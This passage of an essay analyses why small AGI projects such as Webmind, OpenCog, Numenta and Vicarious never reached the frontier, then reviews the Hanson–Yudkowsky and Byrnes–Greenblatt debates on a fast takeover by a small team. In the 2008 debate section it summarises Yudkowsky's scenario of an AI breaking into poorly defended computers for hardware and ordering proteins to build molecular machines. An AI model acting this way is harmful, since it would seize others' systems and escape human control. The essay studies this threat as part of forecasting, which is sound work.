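Recognition runs in both directions. Take an image in which two letters could be either "rn" or "m":

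1. On the way up, the network combines edges into strokes and strokes into letters. It quickly produces a list of candidates, including "r", "n" and "m", with a rough score for each.
2. On the way down, it takes each promising candidate and works out exactly where its strokes would have to be. It rejects those that don't fit the edges in the image.
3. It then chooses the set of letters that explains the whole image best. "m" and "n" can't both claim the same stroke, so accepting one counts against the other.

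An ordinary image-recognition network makes only the upward pass. The downward pass takes more time, but it lets an RCN separate overlapping letters and identify which edges belong to each. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2002, when he insisted that an AI's senses should also run in reverse.

### Breaking CAPTCHAs

Vicarious tested the idea on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors to websites once had to type to prove they were human. In October 2013 it announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo and PayPal up to 90% of the time. It released a video but no paper, so other researchers couldn't check the method. Luis von Ahn, who helped invent the CAPTCHA, was unimpressed because people kept making such claims.

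George and colleagues published the details four years later in *Science*, in a paper titled *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs*. Their RCN solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. These rates are well below the announcement's upper figure of 90%. People solve about 87% of reCAPTCHAs.

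For reCAPTCHA, the RCN learned from about five clean examples of each character and never trained on a distorted one. George and colleagues estimated that a comparable neural network needed a training set 50,000 times larger, made up of actual CAPTCHAs. They also trained a neural network that solved 89.9% of one type of CAPTCHA, more than the RCN managed on any of the four services. But when they spaced the letters 15% further apart, which hardly affects people's ability to read them, the network's accuracy fell to 38.4%, and at 25% it fell to 7%. In a separate test on words in photographs, the RCN slightly outperformed a leading Google system that had used about 300 times as much training data.

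The spacing test is the best evidence for Vicarious's approach. The neural network had apparently learned patterns specific to one CAPTCHA generator, while the RCN had learned the shapes of letters. Training a network on more varied spacing would improve its results, but someone would have to foresee the variation and supply the examples.

The CAPTCHA result was weaker as a milestone towards general intelligence. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1% of them, because an attacker can keep trying. By early 2014, Google's researchers had reached 99.8% accuracy on the hardest reCAPTCHAs with a neural network, and Google then began replacing distorted text with other checks. Vicarious was also not the only group to use a generative model. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2016) used one too and reported very high recognition rates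 on several kinds of CAPTCHA, though on images the model itself had generated.

Letters also suit an RCN unusually well. There are only a few dozen of them, their outlines define them, and their colour doesn't matter. The researchers made the task easier by choosing fonts that resembled those in the CAPTCHAs. A crumpled shirt or a sleeping cat has no fixed outline to learn. Vicarious never published a competitive result on ImageNet, the standard test of recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

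Newer CAPTCHAs require people to slide puzzle pieces, rotate pictures or click on objects. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) tested general models that can see and operate a screen, using 26 types of CAPTCHA. After extra training, a model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better on average than a program built for CAPTCHAs. The model had learned from a large amount of data, an approach Vicarious had hoped to avoid.

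### From games to warehouses

In 2017 Vicarious published a second promising idea, Schema Networks, which learned rules of cause and effect from simple video games, such as that a ball bounces off a wall. They could use those rules to plan when the game changed. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, the company reported that Schema Networks learned faster and adapted better than two neural-network methods. But Vicarious gave the program a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it did not have to find them itself, which was the part of the problem that neural networks were solving best.

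By then the company needed a business, and it chose robots. In February 2020, when the investor Vinod Khosla took part in a $50 million funding round, Vicarious' *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020) described the company as "robotics-focused". Its robots picked, packed and stacked goods for other companies. This work suited its research, because a packing line may handle new products every week and its owner won't want to photograph each one thousands of times. But customers pay for correctly packed boxes regardless of the method the robot uses.

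Vicarious raised about $250 million in total, nearly twelve times what Webmind raised. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* lists Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung among its investors. Lack of money therefore cannot be the main reason Vicarious failed to build a general AI. The company published no system that combined its work on vision, planning and robots.

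In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious for an undisclosed price. Phoenix went to Intrinsic with most of the engineers and business staff who moved, while George and a smaller group joined Shane Legg's DeepMind.

Intrinsic moved into Google in February 2026, according to The American Bazaar. It remains a distinct group but works closely with DeepMind and uses Google's Gemini models. These are large neural networks of the kind Vicarious had hoped to surpass with far less data.

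## Why none of the projects reached the frontier

None of the projects' designs reached the frontier, meaning the most capable general AI systems of the day. The engineers who left Vicarious for Google's parent company now work close to it, but they got there without the design they had spent years developing. Founders and critics have blamed hardware, data, the lack of a good test, customers, a shortage of staff and the theories themselves. The projects differ enough to check these explanations, because each one is much weaker if a project without that problem also fell short.

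| Explanation | Fits best | Fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Webmind: its engine was hundreds of times too slow to teach | Vicarious: it could have paid for a training run the size of GPT-3's |
| Too little data and learning | OpenCog: people or virtual worlds had to supply many of its symbols | Numenta: its software learned from every reading it received |
| No external measure of progress | OpenCog: Goertzel thought no test meaningful until nearly everything worked | Vicarious: it published success rates on other companies' CAPTCHAs |
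| Commercial diversion | Adaptive AI: call-centre work twice displaced its research | NARS: it has never depended on customers |
| Too few people | NARS: one researcher, later with students and volunteers | Webmind: 130 staff at its peak |
| Mistaken theory | Vicarious: it had money, engineers and twelve years | NARS: its theory makes few predictions that could fail |

The Singularity Institute is missing from the table because it stopped before it had a program for any of these problems to hold back.

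### What the hardware allowed

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A good desktop computer of about 2003 had a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor, which could perform at most 12 billion such operations a second. A well-written program might have averaged 5 billion.

AlexNet was the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and made most AI researchers take neural networks seriously again. It needed about 1.4 billion operations to classify a photograph and twice as many again to adjust itself afterwards. Its makers ran through their photographs about 90 times:

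1.2 million photographs × 90 × 4.3 billion operations ≈ 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>

Two graphics cards with a combined top speed of about 3 trillion operations a second ran for five to six days. An estimate based on this hardware gives a similar figure if the cards averaged a third of their top speed.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on 300 billion tokens. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two for the prediction and four for the adjustment:

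175 billion × 300 billion × 6 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| System | Operations | Time on a desktop of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's first Atari program, one game (2013) | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | About a week |
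| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | About 3 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 2 million years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | About 3 billion years |

The Atari figure is based on the size of DeepMind's network, which needed about 6 million operations to process a screen and trained on 160 million screens. It excludes the computation needed to run the game. The program also kept a million past screens, about 7 gigabytes, which a desktop of 2003 would have had to store on its hard disk. Any of the groups could have run this experiment with some patience.

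A small team at the time could barely have trained AlexNet. A hundred desktops could have done it in about 12 days if they had shared the work perfectly, but the office networks of the time would have made it take several times longer. Nobody could have trained GPT-3, which would have taken about 280 years on Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

The gap between small teams and frontier models has since grown much wider. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold a year. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors. If each averages 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, together they do in one second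 what would take the old desktop over 600 years.

So even a group that had worked out how to build a large language model in 2003 could not have trained one. But most of the projects lasted well beyond 2003. By 2012, two graphics cards like those used to train AlexNet cost about $1,000, and OpenCog, NARS, Numenta, Vicarious and Voss's company were all still active.

When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a well-funded company could also have afforded to train a model like it. A leading graphics processor could average about 28 trillion operations a second and cost roughly $1.50 an hour to rent. At that speed and price, training GPT-3 would take 355 years of processor time and cost about $4.7 million. Failed attempts, data and salaries would have multiplied the cost, but Vicarious raised $50 million in February 2020 alone. Vicarious was pursuing a different idea, so it did not pay for such a training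 run.

Webmind's engine was too slow, but that is only part of the explanation. If it was 300 times too slow in 2001, and computers doubled in speed every 18 months, ordinary progress would have closed the gap by about 2013. Webmind's successors had those faster machines and still didn't have a system they could teach like a child.

### Data and learning

The photographs used to train AlexNet were as hard to get as its hardware. They came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009 after paying many online workers to label pictures. Caltech 101, one of the best-known collections of 2003, had about 9,000 images, less than 1% of the number AlexNet used. A team that assembled a hundred desktops in 2003 would therefore have had very few labeled images to train on.

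Text was more plentiful. Google's index already covered over three billion web pages in 2003, and Webmind had set out to build a program that read the internet. Its engineers tried to turn documents into explicit concepts and relations, which requires a program that already understands a good deal of language. A model like GPT-3 only has to predict the next token. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody needs to label anything or decide in advance what the concepts are.

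OpenCog is the clearest case of too little learning, since its reasoner could not start until someone had supplied the symbols it reasoned with. Numenta fits this explanation less well, because its HTM software learned continuously from raw, unlabeled data by predicting what came next. Language models learn by a very similar kind of prediction, yet Numenta tested HTM mainly with small networks and simple streams of data. Learning by prediction was therefore not enough, and Numenta would also have needed a version that kept improving as it grew. It published no evidence that HTM did.

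### Measures of progress

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto, and the contest's organisers scored it against labels they had withheld from the entrants. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers could also tell which parts of the design mattered, because removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

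Goertzel could not test the parts of CogPrime by removing them, because the system had no overall score. A programmer who removed the link between PLN and ECAN, for example, could not measure whether the whole system got better or worse.

Language models later gained an even more useful measure. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell smoothly as training compute increased:

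loss ∝ compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls by about 11% with ten times the compute. A laboratory could measure this trend on small models and estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying for it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss "an excellent research tool", although it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that now follows the first stage of training. None of the small AGI projects had a similar trend to show investors.

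Vicarious's difficulty was its choice of test rather than a lack of measurement, since it published its results in detail. Success with letters need not carry over to photographs. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark had the same limitation, and Numenta had also designed it. ImageNet had flaws too, but the methods that won there also improved face recognition, self-driving cars and the analysis of medical scans.

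### Customers and staff

Adaptive AI lost years to commercial work, and Voss understood why other projects would too. He told Faggella that until a system gets close to human-level intelligence, "narrow applications are preferable and more effective".

At first, neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had to serve customers. DeepMind had no significant product when Google bought it, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. This freedom probably helped them, but Wang has had it for decades and the Singularity Institute had it from the start. Freedom from customers gives researchers more time, which is useful only if their approach can improve with it.

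Team size explains even less. Three people made AlexNet, and Krizhevsky trained it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. OpenAI's first GPT paper had four authors when it came out in 2018. The GPT-3 paper had 31, because training at that scale requires people to manage the hardware, clean the data and test the result. NARS would surely have moved faster with 30 engineers, but Webmind had more than 30 and mostly produced a system too complicated to tune.

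### Mistaken theories

The other explanations mostly don't apply to Vicarious, which leaves its belief that a general AI needed a structure taken from the brain and should learn from very few examples. Vicarious was two years old when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and could have changed course easily, but it continued with its own designs.

Nearly all the teams similarly believed that success depended on finding the right design. AlexNet, by contrast, used techniques that were mostly more than twenty years old. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," the paper that introduced it, said that faster graphics cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve its results. OpenAI later made a similar bet that more computing power and data would improve language models.

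Having the correct theory does not fully explain why some groups succeeded. The AlexNet paper states that its authors expected unsupervised pre-training to improve the network but left it out to keep their experiments simple. The field soon found that image networks with enough labelled data did not need it. The mistake did no harm because the team could see from the test results that the network worked. A mistaken theory did far more harm in a project where no result could expose it, so mistaken theory and the lack of a measure should be considered together. Together they account for more of the cases than any other pair of explanations.

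Some of the older methods also had merit. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a 2026 program with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, much as OpenCog's MOSES did, to find short programs that explain a visual puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Leading language models score well above that, but it would have been a striking result for any of the small projects, and a computer of 2003 could have run the program in minutes or hours. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They combined their program with a neural one, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

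NARS is the hardest project to call a failure, because Wang never promised high performance on any particular task. But since no poor result could refute his theory, he also had little reason to change it.

Most AI research of the 2000s, including well-staffed work at universities and large companies, led nowhere near the frontier either. The small AGI projects missed a method that nearly everyone else missed, so their failure doesn't show that they were unusually misguided.

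### From the mailing lists to DeepMind

One member of the small AGI community, Shane Legg, did reach the frontier. Before he helped to found DeepMind, he had worked on two of these projects, first at Webmind until it closed and then at Adaptive AI.

He next took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, the theorist whose work had persuaded Goertzel and Pennachin that only efficiency stood between them and AGI. Legg and Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent π by the reward it earns in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

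Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that plays chess very well but does badly in every other environment gets a low score.

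Nobody can calculate this number, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. But a practical test based on it should put one agent in many different environments, with rewards that don't come from the agent's designers. A collection of old video games meets these requirements quite well.

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, at University College London, where both were doing research linked to neuroscience. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 and needed an investor who would fund AGI research without expecting a product soon. Peter Thiel, who had supported the Singularity Institute for years, was an obvious candidate. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August and met Thiel at a party at his house. Hassabis talked to him about chess, and Thiel invited him back the next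 day. Thiel's fund invested £1.4 million.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another Singularity Institute donor, also backed the company early. The early investment was small compared with the $21 million Webmind had spent. The institute never wrote its seed AI, but its conference and supporters helped start one of the laboratories that came to dominate the field.

Like the earlier projects, DeepMind was small and openly aimed at AGI, and Hassabis looked to the brain for ideas. But it used other people's methods more readily. Volodymyr Mnih, a former student of Hinton's, led the work that combined a neural network with Q-learning, the reinforcement-learning method from the 1980s that Hammer later compared with NARS. In December 2013 the resulting program played seven Atari games from the screen image alone. It beat earlier programs on six and an expert human player on three. Google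 bought DeepMind the following month for a reported £400 million, which gave its researchers access to Google's computers.

Other researchers also moved to frontier labs. Dileep George went from Vicarious to DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Yudkowsky on logic at MIRI's 2012 workshop, moved to OpenAI. In 2017 he, Legg and several others published a way of training an AI from human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one, and the AI learns to predict these choices and act in the ways people prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn its text-predicting models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

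OpenAI's own path was less direct than it now looks. It started in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Thiel and others, and spent its first years on robots, games and software for other researchers. Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, was its research director. After the first GPT showed that predicting text produced skills useful for other tasks, OpenAI made GPT-2 about ten times larger, and GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company because its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers. Microsoft invested the first billion that July.

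### The founders' replies

Goertzel, Voss and Hawkins have never accepted that they lost fairly. One of their arguments is that the large laboratories, by relying on scale, have built something impressive that is not general intelligence, and will have to return to the kind of ideas the three men pursued. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, Goertzel called its Pro version "a remarkable technical achievement" but said it was not AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*.

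Recent figures from Anthropic give the reply some support. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He added that many recent gains came from better algorithms as well as more compute. So ideas clearly matter, and training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

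Even 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take a 2003 desktop about 630 million years. The better algorithms also improve large neural networks, and researchers find them largely by running experiments on big clusters, so they are not evidence for a return to hand-designed architectures. If scale was unnecessary, one of the small designs should by now be able to match a large model on some broad test, even a modest one, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Voss's and Numenta's best results are some evidence of this, but only for tracking simple facts and recognising 77 objects, respectively.

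Another explanation is that nobody funded the designs properly, which is largely true of OpenCog, NARS and Adaptive AI. Nobody can rule out that CogPrime would have surprised its critics if a hundred good engineers had worked on it for ten years. But Webmind, Vicarious and SingularityNET weaken this explanation, since each had substantial money for at least a few years.

Neural-network researchers received their largest sums after AlexNet, the Atari program and the first GPT had worked on a small scale. DeepMind raised its first money on the strength of a plan, but it produced the Atari result within about three years. Goertzel and Voss mostly asked investors to pay for the complete system before any part of it had beaten the alternatives on a task that outsiders cared about, so an investor who refused was not necessarily short-sighted.

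### How the AGI community judges GPT-6 Astra

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived" (The Next Web, 2026). His post congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, a model trained on Nvidia chips. Brockman also thought OpenAI had achieved AGI. The AGI Society, which runs the conference and journal that grew out of Goertzel's circle, published its assessment on 10 September, a week after the model's launch.

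It first objected that neither man had named a definition or a test. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid for. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

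The AGI Society accepted Astra's scores as evidence on several dimensions that researchers associate with general intelligence. Besides the mathematics and game results, the Society listed 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nobody had yet tested Astra on some of the other dimensions.

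The AGI Society also insisted on judging one system at a time. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The Society therefore did not count generating the proposed proof as something Astra could do.

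This is a fair way to handle the claim, and much less dismissive than Goertzel's and Voss's usual remarks about language models. It also exposes an old weakness, because a quarter of a century after this community took up the goal, the AGI Society wrote that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Other experts don't have one either. The computer scientist Toby Walsh offered a reasonable suspicion rather than a test when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

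The most specific remaining gap, which Voss and Wang would recognise, is in carrying over what is learned from one task to the next. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI* (2026), a Chinese article on the claims made for Astra, reports that the model invented its own notation while exploring unfamiliar environments but could not reuse it across tasks. The time it could work alone also fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Astra soon lost its lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities.

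## What the record says about a small team starting a fast takeover

GPT-6 Astra held its lead for only about two months. Robin Hanson had expected rival AI projects to stay close together like this, whereas Yudkowsky expected one project to get too far ahead for anyone to catch. They argued about this on Hanson's blog in November and December 2008, when most of the small AGI projects were still active.

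### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would at some point improve itself far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Most critics doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that one project could gain so much while the rest of the world did not advance.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks an investor for money. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a small team with a self-improving AI was any more plausible.

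The closest real case Hanson knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that they use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It understood computers years before almost anyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 2010 he made the same point about cities. A city works well when people have got a great many details right, so, he argued, nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that makes New York worthless.

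Hanson also wrote that one competitor can pull further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early success makes later success easier. He wrote that the gap shrinks when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products.

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how fast a competitor's output improves the competitor's own ability to produce. A seed AI would redesign the system that does the designing, whereas inventing the mouse did not give Engelbart a better brain. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. At 10% a year, $100 grows to $300 in twenty years if the interest is set aside, and to $673 if it is reinvested. He expected self-improvement to be much less steady than compound interest. A compiler that optimizes itself gets faster once and then stops improving. An AI good enough to keep finding improvements would accelerate,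 and he thought anything between these two outcomes was very unlikely.

An AI might also get more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, so it breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet. If it took over a million of them and could divide the work perfectly, the improvements would take 18 days.

Yudkowsky thought the AI could order custom proteins by post and use them to start making molecular machines. Hanson's best objection to this route to a takeover was that a week-old program would have to know a great deal to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world. An AI with a large lead in software would still need factories, money or people willing to help it.

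### The argument over Cyc

Hanson used Cyc, Lenat's hand-typed collection of common-sense knowledge, as evidence against a takeoff that depended on a clever design. Yudkowsky admired Lenat's earlier program Eurisko and thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. But Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so he started Cyc. If he was right, a small team with an excellent design would still lack the knowledge its program needed. Hanson found this plausible, though he did not think Cyc was anywhere near human-level AI.

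Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost nothing but "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would contain something like "G17 G4 G9" instead of "Paris is the capital of France", which Yudkowsky thought would make it obvious that Cyc had never known anything about Paris. Hanson answered that a person who heard and spoke only random symbols could not hold a conversation either. He thought nobody knew yet whether answering encyclopedia questions would be a good first ability for an AI.

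Large language models start with the kind of meaningless symbols Yudkowsky described in his test, because they receive each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number. From trillions of examples, they learn how these symbols relate to one another, and can then discuss Paris sensibly. Lenat and Hanson were therefore right that an AI would need an enormous amount of content, and Yudkowsky was right that people could not supply it by typing in statements one at a time. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's collection if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, but the companies that trained language models used ordinary text.

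This is of limited help to small teams. They can download much of the same text, but they can't afford to train a frontier model on it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on deep learning

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote that a simple design had played better without centuries of human knowledge of Go, and counted this in his favour. Hanson replied that simple, general tools had long outperformed humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that a limited number of these tools had never come close to producing AGI.

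Neither man changed sides after ChatGPT. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky admitted that adding more layers to the same kind of network had taken GPT-4 further than he expected. In March of that year, Hanson wrote that a sudden local takeoff still required a series of unlikely assumptions, including that an AI finds a vastly better way to improve itself and its owners fail to notice.

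A small-team takeoff requires Yudkowsky to be right about both design and who would benefit. So far he has been closer to right about design, since a few fairly simple ideas replaced most of the parts that earlier researchers had built by hand. But Hanson has been closer about who would benefit. Several large companies have made most of the progress, and they copy one another and sell products to pay for the next model.

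### How much eight failures count

The small AGI projects amount to eight attempts if Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog are counted separately. Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much their failure should matter.

Suppose someone begins 50% sure that a small team could build AGI. If this is false, all eight projects are certain to fail. If it is true, suppose each project has a 5% chance of success and the projects are independent. The chance that all eight fail is then 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 0.66, and the new probability that a small team could do it is

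(0.5 × 0.66) / (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.40.

The eight failures count most against the views of people who expected the most, such as anyone who found Goertzel's early forecasts convincing. Suppose someone was 50% confident that projects like these could succeed. If they had thought this gave each project a 30% chance, they would have expected all eight to fail only 6% of the time, and their confidence should drop to about 5%. If they had thought it gave each project a 1% chance, their confidence should drop only to 48%.

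But the projects were not independent, since nearly all of them relied on finding the right design. Suppose this shared approach had a 50% chance of being workable, and each project had a 60% chance of success if it was. Each project's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that all eight fail is about 50%, and the probability falls only to 33%.

The hardware of the time may also have been too slow for any AGI design to work. If there was an 80% chance of that, there was a 90% chance that all eight projects would fail, even if a small team could succeed on faster machines.

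| Assumptions, if a small team could build AGI | Chance that all eight fail | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance each, independent | 66% | 40% |
| 30% chance each, independent | 6% | 5% |
| 30% chance each, through one shared approach | 50% | 33% |
| The same, with an 80% chance that the hardware was too slow | 90% | 47% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that the same eight failures can be strong evidence or almost none. The allowance for hardware applies only to predictions about later computers. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the day, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human's. He called this a rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. Anyone who held that view cannot attribute the failures to inadequate hardware, so they count in full as evidence.

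The record is also nearly silent about speed, since none of the projects got as far as an AGI that could improve itself.

### Byrnes's case for a cheap new method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the strongest recent case that the "brain in a box in a basement" is still likely. He argues that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever companies add to them, and expects somebody to find a different learning method, similar to the one in the human cortex. He believes the cortex starts out almost blank and learns with one fairly simple algorithm, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome and the same brain that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.

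This is close to what Hawkins believed when he founded Numenta, except that Byrnes hopes nobody succeeds until people know how to make such an AI safe.

Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card would provide about enough computing power for the new method, even for training. He expects training to take a thousand times less compute than it did for the language models of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the new method would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. At the 2025 price per operation given in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one training run would cost around $13,000.

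Byrnes also expects very little work to remain once the method produces anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, but a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. Its developers would therefore face nearly all the hard problems before anyone else took an interest. After that, they could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. He thinks it would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly during a single training run. It would not need recursive self-improvement, although that could make the last part faster.

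If he is right, the developers would probably never release an early version as a product, so the public would get no warning. Tens of thousands of people around the world could train such an AI, and governments that monitored large data centres would miss most of these people. He guesses that the method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

The failures of the 2000s hardly affect this argument. The desktop computer of 2003 would have needed about 127,000 years to perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and the pair of graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 would have needed about 600. By 2020 the same computation would have cost about $300,000, which Vicarious could easily have paid. So even if the small AGI projects had known how to build what Byrnes describes, there were only a few years in which they could have done it.

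The search for ideas is better evidence against Byrnes. Numenta and Vicarious spent more than thirty years between them looking for principles of intelligence in the brain, and neither found a method that learned nearly as broadly as a person. Byrnes accepts that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex learns. He answers that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize.

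His example, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This fits his view that a hard problem can give way after decades of failure, but it is also awkward for him. He expected language models to remain research aids, in the same category as a search engine, yet an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help find his new method, and the large laboratories have the best such AIs.

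Byrnes can point to other evidence that language models still lack something. He wrote that they could not found and build up a company without human help. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own real tasks, and that none met its standard for an employee.

### Replies to Byrnes

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a weaker and more expensive version of any new method would come first. He expected that, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. He also thought developers would combine the early version with language models, making the new method part of the existing trend. He added that a simple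 core does not guarantee quick progress, since modern language models took years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work.

Both men used Go as evidence. Byrnes thinks a program like AlphaGo Zero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to get far beyond it. Greenblatt replied that Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He also noted that one version of AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of training. So the field progressed gradually, but the team that trained this program saw it overtake the best players in about a day. Other people had fair warning that computers were getting good at Go, but not of the day one would surpass every human.

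Another commenter argued that evolution builds a brain in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain may therefore depend on something like twenty separate innovations, and a team that had found only a few of them would first have a slow or expensive AGI. A third person answered that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This answer is fair if researchers copy the brain, but weaker if they invent their own method and test it as they go.

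Greenblatt put the chance of a true basement takeoff at about 3%. He defined this as a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% figure makes their disagreement look larger than it is.

Greenblatt also treated the huge investment in AI as two-to-one evidence for a more gradual takeoff, because Yudkowsky's side had not predicted it. Applying that ratio to the last row of the table would lower 47% to 31%. This is only a rough guide, because his estimate was about the speed of takeoff rather than the size of the team.

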